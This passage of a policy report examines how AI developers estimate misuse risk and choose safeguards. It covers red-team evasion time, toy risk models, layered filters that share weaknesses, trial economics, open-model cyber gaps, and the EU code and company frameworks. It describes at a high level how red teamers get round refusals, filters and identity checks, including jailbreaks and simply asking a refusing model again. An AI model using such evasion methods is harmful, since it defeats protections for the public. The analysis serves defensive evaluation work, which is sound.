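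Readers cannot use these publications to calculate a detection rate or to judge whether a provider chose representative cases. For example, OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had banned in the Russian campaign. Companies share more detailed information with each other privately. At the hearing where Joyce testified, Chris Meserole described a channel that the Frontier Model Forum runs for sharing information about threats. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

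Goldstein and Sastry noted in 2024 that no third party verified whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. Outsiders could test this with planted accounts, but without the company's permission they risk a ban or legal trouble. Goldstein and Sastry cite a proposal to protect good-faith researchers from both.

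## Choosing safeguards on incomplete evidence

A developer has to choose safeguards before anyone knows how much misuse they prevent. It can combine the available measurements with expert judgement to estimate the total risk, or compare its options without that estimate.

### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could estimate the risk. The developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm a year. The argument covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks attempting to cause large-scale harm by one route. It has four steps:

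1. Experts write harmful requests that represent the route, and red teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards), then plots how many requests each red teamer fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.
2. The developer tests account bans separately, because real bans would keep interrupting the red teamers. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. Another team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts.
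3. A quantitative model converts the total effort into expected harm.
4. Red teaming continues after release, and the developer updates the estimate with the results.

The model in the third step multiplies three quantities:

risk = a × D × average chance of success.

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The chance of success depends on how long each novice is willing to keep trying. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

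Safeguards enter the model as lost time. Suppose a novice can use the answers to Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days. Then

p(safeguarded, r/Q + E(r)) = p(unsafeguarded, r/Q),

where p is the chance of success after that many days. If a novice would have a 5% chance after three months with the unsafeguarded model, and evasion takes another three months, the same 5% chance now takes six months. Safeguards prevent harm in this model because some people run out of patience before they succeed.

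After release, red teamers may search for jailbreaks for months and buy them on black markets, as offenders could. If the risk is forecast to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked this deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. The risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. That result depends on the example's settings, and a month would be too slow for harm that someone could cause in days. The paper leaves such fast threats as an open problem.

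### How much depends on judgement

Red teaming supplies only the evasion time. Experts have to estimate the other inputs, sometimes with help from capability tests:

- the number of attempts a year;
- the damage from a success;
- how long novices persist;
- their chance of success without the assistant and with an unsafeguarded one;
- how many answers a day they can use;
- how much time they could save by getting round bans illegally, which red teamers cannot try.

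Experts also judge whether the requests represent the route and whether the model's simplifying assumptions err on the side of caution.

An invented example shows how much these judgements matter. Suppose 20 novices a year make an attempt, and each success does $50 million of damage. 80% of the novices give up after a month, and 20% persist for six months. Without the assistant, the persistent novices have a 1% chance of success and the others have none. With the unsafeguarded assistant, the chance of success is negligible after two weeks, 1% after one month, 3% after two, 5% after three and 10% after six. Safeguards double the time needed to reach each of these chances.

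The persistent novices then have a 5% chance of success, and the others have almost none. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.2 × 5% = 0.20 a year, compared with 0.04 without the assistant. The assistant adds 0.16 expected successes a year, or $8 million of expected harm, and passes if the limit is $10 million. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | From | To | Added harm per year |
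|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | $8 million |
| Attempts a year | 20 | 40 | $16 million |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $100 million | $16 million |
| Novices who persist for six months | 20% | 30% | $12 million |
| Persistent novices' chance without the assistant | 1% | 3% | $4 million |
| Attempts once the assistant exists (still 20 without it) | 20 | 30 | $13 million |
| Time needed with safeguards | Doubled | Tripled | $4 million |
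| Time needed with safeguards | Doubled | No increase, because of a universal jailbreak | $26 million |

Four of the five changes to the judged inputs push the assistant over the limit, even though the red team's result stays the same. One of them, a rise in attempts once the assistant exists, also breaks the model's assumption that the number of attempts is fixed. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post on cyber risk, avoids that assumption by estimating the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker separately, so that AI can raise either.

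Estimates for real threats can be just as sensitive. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts and forecasters considered what would happen if AI made elite hacking skills widely available. Their median estimates of annual damage rose two- to fivefold, and that range alone could change many decisions.

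Using cautious inputs does not solve the problem, because the margins of caution multiply. In the example, doubling the number of attempts, the damage and the share of persistent novices would multiply the added harm by eight, to $64 million. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model" and warn that overly cautious estimates risk "crying wolf", but they still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right when every defensible set of inputs leads to the same decision, or when the model shows which input most needs better evidence. If some defensible inputs put the estimated harm above the limit and others put it below, the model cannot settle whether to release the assistant.

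### Comparing options without a risk estimate

Comparing two safeguards requires fewer guesses than estimating the total risk. In the example, tripling the time novices need adds half as much harm as doubling it, regardless of the number of attempts, the damage per success or the share of novices who persist. A developer that cannot justify its estimates of those three quantities can still compare safeguards by their measured effect, how much they burden legitimate users, how easily it could reverse them, and the worst plausible outcome.

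| Option | Measured effect | Cost to legitimate users | Reversibility | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning after a suspicious request | Turned people away from decoy websites; untested on chatbots | A brief interruption | Easy | Determined offenders ignore it |
| Stricter cyber filter | Recall on labelled requests; effect on attacks unknown | More refusals for defenders | Easy | Defenders lose systems they could have saved |
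| Identity check | No clear published estimate | Delay, lost privacy, and exclusion of people without documents | Easy to end, but a leak is permanent | Thieves steal the identity records |
| Keeping a model's weights private | No direct measurement | People cannot run or adapt the model themselves | Easy, by releasing the weights later | Useful research and defensive work never happen |

The developer can start by ruling out any option with an intolerable worst outcome. Among the rest, it can look for the option with the largest effect and acceptable drawbacks, using the cautious end of each confidence interval. If two options are close, the one that is easier to reverse is preferable because the developer can correct a mistake. This method cannot show that the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer could pick the best filter available and still have good reason not to release the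 model.

Expert opinion can suggest safeguards to consider, but agreement among experts doesn't measure how much harm a safeguard prevents. In the survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), for example, 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce that risk.

### When a trial is worth its cost

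A trial is worth running if its result could change which safeguard the developer chooses, and if the better safeguard will remain the better choice long enough to repay the cost of the trial. Suppose users of a service commit fraud that costs victims $10 million a year, and the developer can afford either human review of flagged accounts or an identity check.

Human review reliably prevents $2 million of losses a year and costs $0.5 million, for a net benefit of $1.5 million. The identity check costs $2 million, mostly from the trouble it causes honest customers, and is equally likely to prevent $5 million of losses or none. These figures exclude fraud that moves to another service.

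Now suppose a six-month trial randomly assigns accounts to one safeguard or the other. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of an effective identity check and a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that a useless one works.

| Net benefit per year | If the check works | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Identity check | $3.0 million | −$2.0 million | $0.5 million |
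| Whichever the trial favours | $2.7 million | $1.3 million | $2.0 million |

Without a trial, the developer should choose human review. A trial improves the average result by about $0.51 million a year, but only after it ends. Running it costs $0.3 million. Giving half the accounts the identity check for six months costs another $0.25 million, because the check has a lower expected benefit. If the winning safeguard would otherwise be useful for three years from the start of the trial,

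value of the trial = (2.5 × 0.51) − 0.25 − 0.3 ≈ $0.7 million.

The trial would lose about $0.3 million if the safeguards became obsolete after one year, and would break even if they lasted about 19 months. If the developer ran a small trial and gave everyone else neither safeguard until the results arrived, it would forgo about $0.75 million of benefit during those six months, and the trial's three-year value would fall to about $0.2 million.

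Some trials are not worth running for any length of time. If the identity check cost $4 million, human review would be better even if the check worked, so no trial result could change the choice. If the developer were already 90% sure that the check worked, it would introduce the check straight away, and this trial would improve later decisions by only about $60,000 a year.

For catastrophic misuse, the calculation breaks down, because the developer cannot put a defensible figure on the harm that might occur during the trial.

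### Layers that fail together

Stacking safeguards helps most when the layers miss different cases. For three layers,

share missed by all = (share the first misses) × (share of those the second misses) × (share of those the third misses).

If each of three layers of safeguards misses 10% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three. If all three miss the same requests, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

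A small weakness shared by every layer is enough to remove most of the benefit of layering. Suppose there are three layers, 2% of harmful requests use a disguise that defeats all of them, and the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests overall, together they miss about 2.05%, roughly 20 times the 0.1% expected if all failures were independent. Attackers also look for the shared weakness and tell others about it, so more requests are likely to use the disguise over time. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn got through several layers.

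Karne found that monitors tend to miss the same requests, which is a reason to combine different kinds of safeguard. An identity check and a text filter should share fewer weaknesses than two text filters, although someone with a stolen identity and a good jailbreak can get past both. A developer can test for overlap by trying each later safeguard on the cases that the earlier ones missed.

If three layers of safeguards each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests, together they block almost 3% when their mistakes are independent, but only 1% when they make the same mistakes. Adding dissimilar layers therefore tends to obstruct more legitimate work than adding similar ones, though it also tends to catch more misuse.

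### The outside option of open models

A safeguard on a closed model matters less once offenders can download a comparable open one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

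The institute ran two kinds of test on GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before GLM-5.2. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

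Price and refusals gave attackers little reason to avoid the open models. At advertised prices, a long attack run cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open but did not get as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but the testers usually only had to ask again.

The estimate covers only cyber skills, so it does not measure the gap in biology. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. The institute does not predict whether open models will match the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If they take longer, safeguards on those closed models will remain useful for longer.

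The length of the gap before a comparable open model appears can change a safeguard's value considerably. Suppose a safeguard prevents $2 million of harm a month until that model appears, and 80% of the blocked offenders then switch to it. Over a year, the safeguard would prevent $11.2 million of harm with a four-month gap, $16 million with a seven-month gap, and $24 million if no such model appeared. A longer gap also gives defenders more time to fix weaknesses, which can reduce harm even after offenders get the open model.

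A six-month trial of a safeguard might finish just as the capability it guards becomes available elsewhere. Trials are therefore more valuable for safeguards that the developer will carry over to its next models, such as identity checks, than for a filter on a capability that only one model has for now.

### A staged procedure

These considerations suggest introducing safeguards in stages:

1. **Protect against catastrophic misuse from the first day.** For categories such as biological weapons, every account gets the full safeguards without waiting for a trial. The developer keeps the categories narrow and offers vetted specialists another route.
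2. **Test additions elsewhere.** On top of existing protections, the developer randomises new safeguards, or the order in which accounts receive them, once independent reviewers have approved the risk to outsiders.
3. **Fix the measurements in advance.** Before the test starts, the developer records the outcome, the comparison group, the duration and the smallest effect that would justify the cost. It cannot then switch to blocked requests if confirmed misuse fails to fall.
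4. **Write the rules for changing course.** The same document states which results would lead the developer to tighten, loosen or stop the safeguard.

Anthropic partly followed this order with Claude Fable 5 when it launched the model with broad blocking of biology queries and narrowed the blocking later.

For an identity check, the rules might look like this. The numbers are invented, and a developer would have to justify its own.

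| Decision | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Tighten | Testers get a false identity accepted in under two hours, or planted accounts show that detection has fallen by half |
| Loosen | The check wrongly rejects more than 1% of legitimate applicants |
| Extend to all accounts | Confirmed misuse falls by at least 20%, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of less than 10% |
| Stop using the check | After six months, the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 10% |
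| Repeat or enlarge the test | The confidence interval includes both useful and negligible effects |

The last rule keeps the developer from treating an inconclusive test as proof that the check is useless. Another trigger can be the price of jailbreaks on black markets. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer buys them when the price falls to what a novice might pay, so a falling price would be a reason to tighten the safeguards before misuse is visible.

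### The risk of keeping useless safeguards

Critics can object that adopting safeguards without evidence entrenches useless ones. An executive who removes a safeguard may get the blame for the next attack, but nobody gets the blame when the safeguard blocks a vaccine researcher's question. So the safeguard stays, and people start to treat the fact that it is still in place as evidence that it works. Bengio and colleagues cite research that gives this objection some support, finding that even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

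One response is to give every untested safeguard an expiry date, after which it lapses unless someone shows evidence for keeping it. This works well for spam or ordinary fraud, where a trial can produce an answer within months.

The reply is weaker for catastrophic misuse, because a developer will probably never have enough cases to measure a safeguard's effect on harm. The developer can still drop a filter that red teamers beat in minutes, or one that adds nothing to the model's own refusals. But a safeguard could pass both tests and still prevent no attacks, perhaps because nobody was going to attempt one. Any precautionary rule will keep some useless safeguards. Keeping the protected categories narrow limits the burden these safeguards impose, which is easier to defend when the harm would be irreversible and legitimate specialists can get access another way.

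### Evidence under the EU code and company frameworks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may also demonstrate compliance by other means, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. The institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code for the most advanced models, which the drafters expected to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

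That chapter lets companies use many kinds of evidence, including question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, human uplift studies and simulations. They can express risk as a probability, a range of damages or a word such as "moderate". Their safeguards must be robust enough against jailbreaks and similar attacks, and they must leave a safety margin in case people get round those safeguards. None of the chapter's examples of suitable tests is a randomised comparison of safeguards on a live service, although the list doesn't rule one out. A company could apparently follow the code without measuring whether its safeguards reduce misuse.

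Some of the chapter's requirements would still help researchers measure this. Before release, companies must report how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. They must also state which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for release, and update the report if one occurs. For most models, they must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. With both versions, these evaluators could run the three-group trial that would separate the model's uplift from the effect of its safeguards.

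The code also supports acting before the evidence is complete. It recognises the precautionary principle where scientific data do not allow a full assessment, and it lists gradual expansion of access as a possible safeguard. Companies need not follow its rules on protecting a model from theft if a more capable open model exists, but this exemption does not cover safeguards against misuse.

Companies' own frameworks leave more to internal judgement. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks in 2025. Several leading developers mention safety cases in their frameworks, but it is disputed whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI. Many frameworks also do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to real-world harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a group at OpenAI advises on whether safeguards are sufficient for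 release. The company's leaders can reject its recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company's original policy required stricter safeguards if a model passed certain capability levels. The company now also publishes Risk Reports, every three to six months according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The first report discusses Anthropic's safeguards as well as its models. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has separate rules on reviewers' access and the content of their reviews. Outside reviewers can check whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but they can check the safeguards'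 effect on misuse only if someone has run a study to measure it.
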